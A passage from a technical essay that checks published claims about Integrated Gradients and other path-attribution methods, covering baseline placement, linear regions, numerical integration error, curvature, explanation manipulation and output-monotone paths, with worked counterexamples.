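This gives scores of (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The method ranks x₂ first at the first input, ties the two features at the second and ranks x₁ first at the third. Yet all three inputs lie in the region where x₁ has three times the weight of x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores at (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) counter-intuitive.

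Their function jumps to 0 just off the diagonal, which no ReLU network can do, but the example survives without the jump. The function

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

is continuous, has the same formulas in the two regions on the diagonal, and gives the same scores. It is also a sum of one-feature functions, so every path from (0, 0) gives these scores. Even methods that use no path have little choice. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness and the dummy axiom force a method to give the entire change in a one-feature function to that feature. If the method is also linear, its scores for F must be (3a − 2, a + 2).

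The scores are therefore correct as an account of where the output came from. At (1.5, 1.5) the output is 6, and x₂ contributes 3.5 of it because x₁ gets its larger weight only above 1. The weights (3, 1) describe how the output would respond to small changes in the features. Weak dependence concerns these local weights, whereas completeness concerns the total output. The example is counter-intuitive only if one expects the two to rank the features in the same order.

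Full-gradients report the input gradients together with bias terms. Throughout the region where both features exceed 1, the input gradients are (3, 1) and the bias terms for the two ReLUs are (−2, 2). At (4, 4), multiplying the gradients by the inputs and adding the bias terms recovers the output, 12 + 4 − 2 + 2 = 16.

### Putting the baseline in the input's region

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) try to derive weak dependence for path methods from the same-region exception. Their Lemma 1 states that a path attribution weakly depends on the input if the baseline comes from the input's neighbourhood, meaning its linear region. In the proof, they write the attribution as an averaged gradient multiplied by x − x′, then assert that "the variation x−x′ can be omitted" because both points lie in one region. This leaves the gradient, which has weak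 dependence.

But Integrated Gradients includes that factor. Inside one region the gradient equals w at every point of the line, so

IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

The region fixes wᵢ, but the displacement xᵢ − x′ᵢ still varies with the input. All the points below lie in the region where both features exceed 1, so the weights are (3, 1) throughout:

| Baseline | Input | Displacement | Integrated Gradients |
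|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 3.5) | (4, 4) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| (3.9, 2) | (4, 4) | (0.1, 2) | (0.3, 2) |
| (3.9, 2) | (4.9, 2.1) | (1, 0.1) | (3, 0.1) |
| (4.1, 3.5) | (4, 4) | (−0.1, 0.5) | (−0.3, 0.5) |

With baseline (3.9, 2) and input (4, 4), the method ranks x₂ first although x₁ has three times its weight. Moving the input to (4.9, 2.1) reverses the ranking, although the baseline, region and weights stay the same. In the last row, x₁ gets a negative score because its baseline value is slightly higher than its input value. So the behaviour that Srinivas and Fleuret objected to still occurs within a single region.

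Yang and colleagues rework the original example and report scores of ε(3, 1) at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), where ε is a scaling factor. The same factor can apply to both features only if both have moved by the same amount, as in the first row of the table.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, also place the baseline in the input's region. Their Proposition 2 relies on a constant ratio between the scores of two features there. The ratio is actually

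IGᵢ / IGⱼ = (wᵢ/wⱼ) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/(xⱼ − x′ⱼ),

which equals wᵢ/wⱼ only if the two displacements are equal. For an image, this means that the baseline must differ from the input by the same amount in every pixel and colour channel. If that amount is c, the scores are c·w, and Integrated Gradients has turned into the plain gradient times a constant.

Sarpong and Commey object that, with a zero baseline, the displacement factor mixes a feature's importance to the model with its difference from zero. The same objection applies to a nearby baseline, with another value in place of zero.

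Equal displacements are not the only way to get weak dependence. It is enough that the displacement itself depends only on the region's weights and bias. Suppose the baseline always lies at distance ε from the input, in the direction in which the output falls fastest. Then x′ = x − εw/‖w‖, and as long as x′ stays in the region, the scores are

IGᵢ = ε·wᵢ²/‖w‖.

These scores are constant within the region and add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they satisfy both weak dependence and the usual sum rule. This does not contradict the argument above, because the baseline now moves with the input. For weights (3, 1) and ε = 0.25, the scores are about (0.71, 0.08), a ratio of 9 to 1. But no score can be negative, whatever the sign of the weight, so the attribution cannot identify evidence against the class. Computing the scores also takes only one gradient, because a path integral would give the same result.

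Averaging over several baselines doesn't remove the displacement either. If the baselines all lie in the input's region and have mean m, the average score for feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ). If they are also spread evenly around the input, m equals x and every average score is zero.

Weak dependence only requires regions to be connected, so a straight line between two points in a region can leave it. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) avoids this problem by working with activation patterns, which record which ReLUs are active. Within one pattern, each ReLU contributes one linear inequality, so the inputs with that pattern form a convex polyhedron, and a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Several such polyhedra can share the same linear function and together form a larger region that is not convex.

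For example, min(ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)) is zero on the L-shaped region where at least one feature is zero or negative. The points (2, −1) and (−1, 2) are both in this region, but the line between them crosses the quadrant where both features are positive. With baseline (2, −1) and input (−1, 2), Integrated Gradients gives (−0.5, 0.5), although the weights at both points are zero. The formula wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) therefore requires the whole line to lie in the region, which a shared activation pattern guarantees.

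### From a shared region to a short distance

Choi and colleagues summarise the theorem as proving that weak dependence is compatible with completeness only if the baseline and the input lie in the same connected component of a piecewise-linear model. They call a bound on ‖x − x′‖ an obvious way to implement this for models in general. Their algorithm goes further and rescales the perturbation to make the distance exactly ε (0.25 by default).

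"Only" is too strong, because the supplement also exempts networks without biases. More importantly, Srinivas and Fleuret's exception holds for completeness in their loose sense, and it applies to the gradient map, not to Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline in the same region. Choi and colleagues also present weak dependence as a formal version of the intuition that features should appear smoothly between baseline and input, but weak dependence compares the maps of different inputs in one region and sets no condition on the points along a path.

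*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) summarizes the theorem more closely but also simplifies it. It states that no complete method can be weakly dependent, and describes a weakly dependent method as one that depends only on the weights of a piecewise-linear model. This omits the exceptions and the bias. The bias matters because the definition allows the map to depend on it, and the proof shows that the impossibility result holds even with that dependence.

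No proof extends the result from baselines in the same region as the input to baselines close to the input. In the two-feature example, (0.99, 0.99) and (1.01, 1.01) are less than 0.03 apart, but the weights are (1, 3) at the first point and (3, 1) at the second. Conversely, (4, 4) and (400, 400) share a region. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input down towards zero never changes which ReLUs are active, so a nearly black version of an image lies in the same region as the image, however far apart they are.

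Any input that is not on a boundary shares a region with all baselines within some distance, but that distance depends on the input. Lee and colleagues show how to calculate such a distance for a fully connected ReLU network. For each neuron, they divide the absolute value of its pre-ReLU input by the length of that input's gradient with respect to the features. The smallest result over all neurons is the distance to the nearest point where the activation pattern changes.

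In an ordinary four-layer network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found a median safe distance of 0.0006 and a maximum of 0.0091 over the 10,000 test images. No two of the images lay in the same linear region. In a recurrent network that identified speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels, the median was about 0.00006. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also reports that normally trained networks have small linear regions, based on simple networks with one hidden layer.

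The default distance of 0.25 is about 400 times the median safe distance for MNIST. The figures are not directly comparable, because Choi and colleagues use other networks and much larger images. A baseline beyond the safe distance can still share the input's region if it lies in a favourable direction, but their method does not check for this. Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger regions, which raised the median safe distance on MNIST to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.0297 with a loss of one percentage point. Even then, a distance of 0.25 would be far outside the guaranteed range for a typical image.

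Whatever fixed distance separates the baseline from the input, weak dependence fails for inputs close enough to a boundary. For the same continuous function F, with the baseline 0.25 away in the direction of steepest fall, the scores at (4, 4) are (0.71, 0.08). At (1.1, 1.1), the baseline has x₁ ≈ 0.86, which puts it in another region, and the scores are (0.44, 0.08). Weak dependence fails because the scores differ even though the weights at both inputs are (3, 1).

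To test whether the two points share a region, one can run the network on both and check whether they have the same activation pattern, meaning the same ReLUs are active. Lee and colleagues use this test with a binary search to find how far one can move in a given direction before the pattern changes.

Two inputs can have the same output but different linear weights. For example, the continuous function F equals 6 both at (1.5, 1.5), where the weights are (3, 1), and at (2, 2/3), where they are (3, 3). Choi and colleagues nevertheless look for a baseline whose class probabilities match those of a slightly altered model, and argue that this leads the baseline to use the same piecewise-linear weights. Yang and colleagues group training images by similar outputs, into only nine neighbourhoods for one network and seven for another, and acknowledge that these merely approximate linear regions.

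The two papers also draw opposite conclusions about how far baselines should be from the input. Yang and colleagues want baselines whose pixel values differ considerably from the input's, so that the baselines can represent absent features. A shared region is compatible with either preference, so weak dependence gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The condition doesn't literally apply to many current networks. Of the six image classifiers that Choi and colleagues test, four use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and so have no such linear regions. In the other two, the scores before the final softmax step are piecewise linear, but Choi and colleagues explain the probabilities after it, whose gradient changes even within a region. The nearest equivalent for a smooth model is a gradient that changes little between baseline and input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that a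 nearly constant gradient would not remove the displacement factor. As a smooth model approaches a linear one, the attributions from every linear method that satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom, and that responds continuously to changes in the model, approach gradient times displacement.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves a result about a baseline's closeness to a counterfactual, rather than to the input. It considers medical data and defines an ideal baseline as a counterfactual version of the patient's data in which only the pathological features have changed. Integrated Gradients then gives zero to all the healthy features, because they have the same values in the input and the baseline. Under mild assumptions, a baseline closer to this counterfactual has a smaller upper bound on the error in its scores. The counterfactual may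 itself be far from the input if the disease is extensive.

A baseline with a smaller upper bound on its error can still have a larger error. Within one linear region, the error in each feature's score is that feature's weight times the baseline's distance from the ideal baseline in that feature. With weights (3, 1), a baseline that is off by 0.1 in x₁ causes an error of 0.3, while one that is off by 0.2 in x₂ causes an error of 0.2.

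## What is proved about curvature

Choi and colleagues argue that keeping the model's curvature low along the path reduces computation and makes the scores steadier. The first benefit concerns only how accurately the computer evaluates the integral along a given path, but the second would still matter if every integral were exact.

### The error of a numerical sum

Software usually approximates the integral for feature i on a straight path of length d = ‖x − x′‖ by averaging the partial derivative gᵢ(t) = ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) at the B points t = 1/B, 2/B, …, 1. Let H now be the largest norm of the Hessian matrix along the path, where the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. By the chain rule, gᵢ changes at a rate of at most H·d.

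Each sampled value stands in for a step of length 1/B. At a distance s before the sampling point, the true derivative differs from the sampled one by at most H·d·s, and integrating this over the step gives an error of at most H·d/(2B²). The B steps together contribute at most H·d/(2B). Multiplying by |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, which never exceeds d, gives

|error in the score of feature i| ≤ H·d²/(2B).

For f(x) = x² from 0 to 1 with B = 10, the sampled derivatives 0.2, 0.4, …, 2 average 1.1, while the true score is 1. With H = 2 and d = 1, the bound is 2/20 = 0.1, which equals the error.

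A path with ten times the curvature needs ten times as many steps to guarantee the same accuracy. This is a good reason to prefer low curvature if gradients take a lot of compute, but a weak reason to choose one path over another. As the number of steps grows, the sum for each path converges to that path's exact integral, and the error bound gives no reason to prefer either integral. There are also easier ways to reduce the error than changing the path. For example, sampling the middle of each step instead of its end gives exactly 1 for x², with the same ten gradients.

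H also depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying a model's output by 10 multiplies both H and the scores by 10, although the model is no less linear. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the Hessian norm by the gradient norm and call the result normalized curvature. This ratio is a better guide than H to the error relative to the size of the scores.

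### The constant in the published bound

Choi and colleagues give a bound of the same form, M·‖x − x′‖²/(2B), but define M as the second derivative of the output with respect to t along the line. That derivative already includes the square of the displacement, so their bound depends on its fourth power. For the function x² on the path from 0 to 0.25, their default distance, ten steps give an error of 0.00625. With M = 0.125, their bound is about 0.0004, which is 16 times too small.

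The second derivative of the output along the path can also be zero when the error is not. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output is zero along the diagonal, so M = 0, and the printed bound implies that a single step is exact. Ten steps give (1.1, −1.1) instead of (1, −1). The two errors cancel in the sum, so a completeness check would not reveal them either. Replacing M with H corrects the bound.

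Choi and colleagues also report that their attributions look consistent whether they use 1, 15 or 30 steps, which they credit to the low curvature of their paths. With one step (B = 1), the method samples only the input itself, so the score is the gradient there times the displacement. If 30 steps give nearly the same result, the integral adds little to that single gradient. Low curvature then reduces the computation needed, but the method loses most of the protection against saturation that path integration was meant to provide.

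### ReLU networks and total variation

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the borders between linear regions, so one step is not always enough. The Hessian is zero almost everywhere, but setting H = 0 ignores these jumps and would wrongly imply that one step always suffices. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.59) from 0 to 1, the true score is 0.41. With ten steps, the sampled derivative is 1 at the five points from 0.6 to 1 and 0 at the others, which gives a score of 0.5.

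A bound that covers jumps uses the total variation Vᵢ of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path, which adds up the sizes of all its rises and falls. Within one step, the derivative differs from its sampled value by at most its variation in that step. The error of the step is therefore at most this variation divided by B, and adding up the steps gives

|error in the score of feature i| ≤ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|·Vᵢ/B,

provided that the path does not run along a border and no sampling point falls exactly on one. In the example, V = 1 and the bound is 0.1, close to the actual error of 0.09. What matters is the total size of the jumps, so a hundred borders where the gradient barely changes can cost less than one where it changes a lot.

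For a smooth model, Vᵢ is at most H·d, so the new bound is at most H·d²/B. This is twice the earlier limit because the new bound allows for a jump at the worst point in a step, whereas a smooth gradient changes gradually. Sampling midpoints halves the worst-case error from jumps, but the error still shrinks only in proportion to 1/B. If the gradient is smooth enough, midpoints improve the rate to 1/B².

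In a ReLU network, the integral is a finite sum of the gradients in each region the line crosses, weighted by the fraction of the line inside that region. Software that located every border between regions could compute the scores exactly with one gradient per region. The approximation error therefore comes from how the software samples the line, even if the network has sharp kinks.

### How fast the sum converges

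The rate also depends on whether the sampling is random. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn at random from the line between an initial baseline and the input. The paper proves that this average equals a single integral in which the gradient at position t has weight G(t), the probability of drawing a baseline at or before t. This is because a baseline at position s contributes only the part of the line after s, so the gradient at t counts whenever s ≤ t.

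With m random baselines, the typical error falls as 1/√m, and each baseline needs its own path integral. Approximating the weighted integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points gives an error that falls as 1/m and takes as much computation as one ordinary run of Integrated Gradients. Reducing the error to a hundredth thus takes 100 times as many points instead of 10,000 times as many baselines. Kamalov and colleagues state the 1/m rate for smooth models, but by the total-variation argument it also holds for ReLU networks.

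The weighted scores no longer satisfy ordinary completeness, because they add up to F(x) minus the average output over the sampled baselines. For F(x) = x² from 0 to 1 with uniform sampling, the score is 2/3 instead of 1, because the average output along the line is 1/3.

Kamalov and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance of a score to a third, if one models the irregularity of the gradient as uncorrelated random noise. They confirmed this by adding such noise to the gradients of three simple functions. But the weights also shrink the signal. For a linear model, the weights halve the score but reduce the standard deviation of the noise only to 58%, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the score.

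### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

The case for robustness starts from an attack described in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a slightly altered version of an image that would keep the network's output the same but have the explanation of a different image. In one example, an image of a dog received the explanation of a cat image.

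This search has no gradient to follow on a ReLU network, because the change in a gradient-based explanation depends on second derivatives, which are zero. They therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus during the search, then tested the altered images on the original network. Softplus is the same smooth approximation that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use, with the parameter written as β instead of α.

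They attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, using 100 random images for each method. The altered images looked very similar to the originals and kept their classifications, with a median change in the output of around 0.001, but their explanations closely resembled the targets. One of the six methods was Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero and 30 steps. The researchers had checked that its scores approximately satisfied completeness, so poor numerical integration probably did not cause the attack's success.

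### The bend of the surface of constant output

Because the attack keeps the output fixed, Dombrowski and colleagues analyse the surface of inputs that share one output value. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction n = ∇F/‖∇F‖ turns only as fast as the surface bends. For a softplus network, they prove that two nearby points p and q on the surface satisfy

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ·ℓ ≤ β·C·ℓ.

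Here ℓ is the length of the shortest route from p to q within the surface, and λ is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood, or the sharpest bend of the surface in any direction. The constant C depends on the network's weights and on a lower bound on the gradient norm nearby.

The proof first shows that the Hessian norm of a softplus network is at most β times a constant set by the weights. Dividing this bound by the gradient norm bounds the rate at which n turns along the surface. Adding up the turns along the shortest route within the surface gives the result. For example, the surfaces of F = x₁² + x₂² are circles. On a circle of radius r, the Hessian norm is 2 and the gradient norm is 2r, so the curvature is 1/r, and moving a distance ℓ along the circle turns the gradient by an angle of ℓ/r.

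Two inputs can be close together even when the path between them along a strongly curved surface is long, which loosens the bound further. The bound is also weak where the model is saturated, because a tiny gradient can easily change direction. Since it is only an upper bound, high curvature allows large changes in the explanation but does not prove that they occur, and the evidence that they do comes from the attack.

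The theorem covers the normalized gradient at a point and involves no integration path, although Choi and colleagues cite this work for the claim that curvature along the integration path affects the sensitivity of the scores. The theorem also concerns a different kind of curvature from the numerical argument. For F = (x₁ + x₂)², the surfaces of constant output are straight lines, so the gradient's direction is constant along them, but the B-step sum still has an error because the gradient's length changes along the path.

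### Smoothing with softplus

The factor β in the bound suggests a remedy, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. The original network still makes the prediction, but the explanation comes from a copy in which softplus with a small β replaces every ReLU. They found that β around 1 works well in practice. As they lowered β on the manipulated images, the original explanations reappeared. Attacks aimed at the smoothed explanations were much less successful than attacks on the unsmoothed ones, though manipulation was still possible.

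SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a similar effect. For a network with a single ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that averaging over a suitable noise distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus network. In deeper networks, they only observed that the two methods produce similar maps. β-smoothing takes less computation because it needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

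The smoothed scores explain a different function from the one that made the prediction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's convergence result doesn't help here, because it applies as the softplus parameter grows, but smoothing requires a small one. At z = 0, softplus with β = 1 returns 0.69 instead of 0, and Srinivas and colleagues note that these offsets build up. Applying softplus n times to zero gives ln(n + 1)/β, or about 2.8 for n = 16 and β = 1. Srinivas and colleagues subtract ln 2/β from the function so that it returns 0 at 0, even when applied repeatedly.

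### Training networks to be less curved

In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues drop the requirement that the output stay constant. They prove that the gradient changes between two inputs by at most the largest Hessian norm times the length of any curve connecting them. For ReLU networks, they replace the Hessian with a sum of jumps at the kinks, so the change depends on the weights and on how many kinks the curve crosses. This is the same idea as the total variation above, applied to two inputs instead of a baseline and an input.

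The follow-up changes the network itself, using smaller weights, softplus activations and a training penalty on the Hessian norm. The researchers tested these measures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, by correlating explanations from before and after adding random noise. With all three measures, the correlation for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.53 to 0.82 at the highest noise level.

Their results for plain gradients include a cleaner test of curvature, because some of the networks differ only in the strength of the Hessian penalty:

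| Hessian penalty | Average Hessian norm | Correlation under noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 503.61 | 0.34 | 85.61% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 21.47 | 0.73 | 85.74% |
| 10⁻² | 0.43 | 0.94 | 80.07% |

All three networks use softplus with β = 10 and no weight decay. The moderate penalty made the explanations much steadier without reducing accuracy, while the strong penalty reduced it by more than five percentage points. This is good evidence that curvature causes instability under random noise, at least in a small network. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the worst direction.

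Computing the Hessian exactly is rarely practical. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses an exact Hessian penalty only on three tabular datasets, and proposes protecting the ranking of the features instead. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) penalizes an approximate Hessian of the training loss. This approximation is non-zero even for ReLU networks, because the final softmax is curved. But it leaves out the jumps in the gradient at the borders between the network's linear regions, so it captures only part of the gradient's variation.

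Other results do not use the Hessian. Wang and colleagues prove that if the output never exceeds M₀ in absolute value, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ changes by at most 2M₀/σ² per unit of change in the input. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) averages attributions over a ball around the input and proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the scores before and after an attack of a given size. The guarantee improves as the ball grows, and the similarity tends to 1 as the radius tends to infinity. In that limit, every input gets the same explanation, so a useless method can be perfectly robust.

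### More integration steps do not help

For Integrated Gradients, a small change η in the input moves every point of the line except the baseline. If the gradient norm is at most L and the Hessian norm at most H in the area between the old and new lines, the scores change by at most

(L + H·d/2)·‖η‖.

The term with L comes from the change in displacement, and the term with H from the change in the gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) proves this limit for one part of the change in its method's scores, and the same argument proves it for Integrated Gradients. The number of steps B does not appear in the limit.

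A worked example shows why. Let

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + 100·ReLU(x₂ − 0.01) − 100·ReLU(x₃ − 0.01),

with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 0, 0). The gradient is (1, 0, 0) all along the line, so one step gives the exact scores (1, 0, 0). Raising x₂ and x₃ by 0.02 leaves the output at 1 but changes the exact scores to (1, 1, −1). The path had no curvature at all, and the instability came from kinks beside it. The numerical error depends only on how the gradient changes along the path, but robustness depends on how it changes in every direction around the path.

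F is a sum of functions of one feature each, so every path to the new input gives the same scores, and bending the path would not help either. Changing the baseline or the model could help.

Experiments on trained networks are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet photographs to disturb only the plain gradient, but the alterations also changed Integrated Gradients, and by more than they changed SmoothGrad. They explain this by a ridge in the network's output. The lines from the baseline to two nearby inputs on opposite sides of the ridge can pass through quite different gradients.

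Myana and colleagues tested six methods on six ImageNet classifiers, using 200 integration steps and random perturbations. The largest change in the scores of Integrated Gradients averaged between 0.35 and 0.90, depending on the network, and was the highest of the six methods on every network. For their own method, the figure was below 0.001. Their method splits each small change in output among the features with nearly equal weights, which keeps individual scores small, and this measure doesn't adjust for the size of the scores. On a measure that does, Integrated Gradients still had much higher values, at 19 to 134 compared with 0.8 to 4.9 for their method. They warn that stability alone does not make an explanation faithful.

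Myana and colleagues' bound also cannot be applied directly to ReLU networks, because the gradient jumps and no finite H exists. They instead apply it to a version of the network smoothed with Gaussian noise, which can be made arbitrarily close to the original. But the upper limit on H grows in proportion to 1/σ as the noise level σ shrinks, so the guarantee disappears as the smoothed network approaches the original.

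### Curvature where the model decides

The model may be curved precisely where it makes its decision. Suppose the output is flat at both ends of a straight path of length d and rises by Δ in between. The slope along the path must then climb from zero and return to zero. If the Hessian norm is at most H, the slope can reach at most H·d/2 at the halfway point, and the total rise is at most H·d²/4. It follows that

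H ≥ 4Δ/d².

Every straight path between the two flat stretches has at least this much curvature. If a method moves the baseline to get a less curved path, the new path must start partway up the rise or stay on one flat stretch, and in both cases the method explains less of the decision.

If both endpoints are fixed, a curved path can avoid some of the model's curvature without changing the total attribution. Paths differ in their scores only because of interactions between features, and these interactions are entries in the Hessian. Avoiding them changes how the method divides the credit for the interactions, and low curvature doesn't establish that the new division is more accurate. Myana and colleagues raise a similar concern about Guided Integrated Gradients, which in their view discards informative gradients along with the noise when it avoids steep regions.

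Some curvature seems unnecessary for prediction. Srinivas and colleagues trained networks with much lower curvature and similar accuracy, and the moderate Hessian penalty in the CIFAR-10 experiments did not reduce accuracy. Someone who deploys such a network gets steadier explanations of the model in use. If the network to be explained already exists, however, its curvature is part of the function that produced the prediction, even if a flatter network could have predicted equally well.

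## The case for a model output that rises along the path

Low curvature limits how quickly the slope of the output changes along a path, but the output can still fall. Choi and colleagues therefore also ask for an output-monotone path, on which the model's confidence in the class never falls.

Intuitively, if the baseline lacks the evidence for a class and the input contains it, the points between them should contain intermediate amounts, and the score should rise along the whole path. A peak midway means that, to the model, an intermediate image is stronger evidence for the class than the input, and a dip below the starting score means that an intermediate image has less evidence than the supposedly empty baseline.

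Peaks and dips also complicate the attributions. If the score climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.6, the attributions add up to 0.5, but they combine a gain of 0.8 with a loss of 0.3, and different features may have produced the gain and the loss.

The baseline isn't always the cause of a peak in the model's output. The straight line from a black baseline passes through dimmed versions of the photograph. If the photograph is overexposed, the model may well be more confident about a dimmer version, and the extra brightness then does count against the class. A path that avoids the peak would hide this negative effect.

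### The argument from distance

Choi and colleagues justify the condition by distance to the input. For any two positions j ≤ k on a straight path γ, the point γ(k) is at least as close to the input as γ(j), so they argue that the model's probability for the class should be at least as high at γ(k).

The premise is true of every straight line, because the distance to the input at position t is (1 − t)‖x − x′‖. It doesn't imply the conclusion, because the output can fall along a straight line. In the earlier example, (x − 1)² first falls from 1 to 0 on the way from 0 to 3. The argument would also apply equally to all classes, but their probabilities sum to 1 and cannot all rise. The condition is thus a requirement that Choi and colleagues place on the baseline without deriving it.

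They also credit Akhtar and Jalwana with a proof that paths from a black baseline have their highest or lowest confidence somewhere between the endpoints. Akhtar and Jalwana are more cautious in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, where they write that it is still unknown whether the paths in existing methods follow the intuition of absence and presence.

A path can be output-monotone for a class's logit but not for its probability. A classifier computes a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any number, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit for the explained class rises from 1 to 2 along the path while the logit for the only other class rises from 0 to 3, the probability of the explained class falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

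### Short paths rise easily

The condition is easy to meet on a short path. Let g be the norm of the gradient at the input, let H bound the Hessian norm nearby, and place the baseline at distance ε from the input in the direction of steepest descent. At distance s from the input, the gradient has changed by at most H·s, so the slope of the output towards the input is at least g − H·s. The output therefore rises along the whole path if ε ≤ g/H. Within a single linear region, the slope is constant, so the output rises from any baseline with a lower score.

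This helps explain the high monotonicity scores that Choi and colleagues measured for their nearby baselines. It also fits their example of a mixture of three Gaussians, in which the output rises along the short path to their baseline but goes up and down along a long path to a random one. But the argument doesn't require the baseline to lack any feature. A path from one clear photograph of a dog to a slightly clearer one can be output-monotone without crossing the part of the input space where the model starts to recognize a dog.

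### Valid path features

Akhtar and Jalwana test each feature separately. At a point x̃ on the path, they call feature i valid if its gradient there has the same sign as at the input and is smaller in size:

sgn(∂F/∂xᵢ(x̃)) = sgn(∂F/∂xᵢ(x)) and |∂F/∂xᵢ(x̃)| < |∂F/∂xᵢ(x)|.

They justify the rule by the shape of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In a well-trained model, the input should lie near a local minimum of the loss. They assume that a point closer to the minimum contains more of the feature than the input does, and that a point farther up the slope contains less. Since gradients shrink near a minimum, their size should indicate how far away it is. The gradient's sign is also needed because a point on the other side of the minimum can have a small gradient too.

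The picture supports the opposite inequality. Take the loss z²/2, whose minimum is at 0 and whose gradient is z, and put the input at z = 1:

| Position | Gradient | In the picture | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Less of the feature than the input | Invalid |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | More of the feature than the input | Valid |
| −1/2 | −1/2 | Other side of the minimum | Invalid |

The rule thus excludes the point meant to represent absence and keeps one that overshoots the input. Reversing the inequality would fix this example but would not work in general. If the output is flat at both ends of the path and steep in between, gradients are small near both the baseline and the input, so their size doesn't distinguish absence from presence.

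The rule also fits poorly with the same authors' advice to place the baseline in the input's linear region. The gradient is constant there, so it is never smaller on the path than at the input, and no point is valid. Their algorithm avoids this by multiplying the gradient at the path point by the remaining displacement, xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, before comparing it with the gradient at the input. But the sign test then depends on whether the feature rises or falls. If a pixel gets darker on the way to the input, the displacement is negative, and within a linear region the algorithm rejects that pixel at every point, whatever its weight.

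### A rising output does not give the sign rule

Choi and colleagues claim that an output-monotone path satisfies a weak version of Akhtar and Jalwana's criterion, in which the gradients at the baseline and the input have the same sign. With a single feature that moves one way, this is correct wherever the gradients are non-zero. With more features it can fail. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + (x₂ − 1/2)²,

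with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the diagonal the output is 2t + (t − 1/2)², whose slope 2t + 1 is always positive. The gradient in x₂, however, is 2t − 1, which changes from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

The slope of the output along the path is a sum over the features, Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(dγᵢ/dt). A rising output only requires this sum to be non-negative. Here x₁ always contributes 2, which outweighs the negative contribution of x₂ during the first half of the path.

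The converse fails too, even for the full rule. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁²/2 − x₂ − 3x₂²/2,

with the same endpoints. On the diagonal the gradients are 2 + t and −1 − 3t. Both keep their signs and grow in size until they reach 3 and −4 at the input, so both features are valid at every earlier point. But the slope of the output is 1 − 2t. The output rises from 0 to 1/4 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0.

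### Discarding invalid points breaks completeness

Akhtar and Jalwana use the rule to filter points. For each feature, their algorithm averages the gradients at only the valid points and multiplies the average by the feature's displacement. They write that the method inherits the axiomatic properties of Integrated Gradients because it uses a straight path.

The function f(x) = x² − x is 0 at both ends of the path from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 0. Its gradient is 2x − 1, which equals 1 at the input. The gradient is positive and smaller than 1 only between x = 1/2 and x = 1, so only these points are valid. Their average gradient is 1/2 and the displacement is 1, so the feature gets a score of 1/2. The algorithm multiplies the gradients by the remaining displacement before the test, but this leaves the same points valid and gives the same score.

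The output falls to −1/4 at the midpoint and then rises back to 0. The filter removes the fall, and dividing by the number of valid points doubles the remaining rise of 1/4. Dividing by the total number of points would give 1/4, which is still wrong because the output is the same at both endpoints. Moving the baseline to 1/2 would also give 1/4, but this would equal the change in output from the new baseline, so completeness would hold. With several features, the filter may keep a different part of the path for each one, and then no single change of baseline reproduces the result.

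Akhtar and Jalwana's ablation on 2,500 ImageNet photographs gives some idea of how much the filter matters. They subtracted deletion scores from insertion scores, so higher is better. On a ResNet-50 network with a black baseline, their filtered integration scored 0.381, compared with 0.371 for Integrated Gradients. Adding their own baselines raised the score to 0.531. On two other networks, filtering gained 0.007 and 0.002 over Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and 0.119 and 0.149 with their own baselines. Most of the improvement therefore came with the new baselines. They did not report results for those baselines without the filter, so the filter may contribute more in combination than alone.

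### Flat stretches of the path

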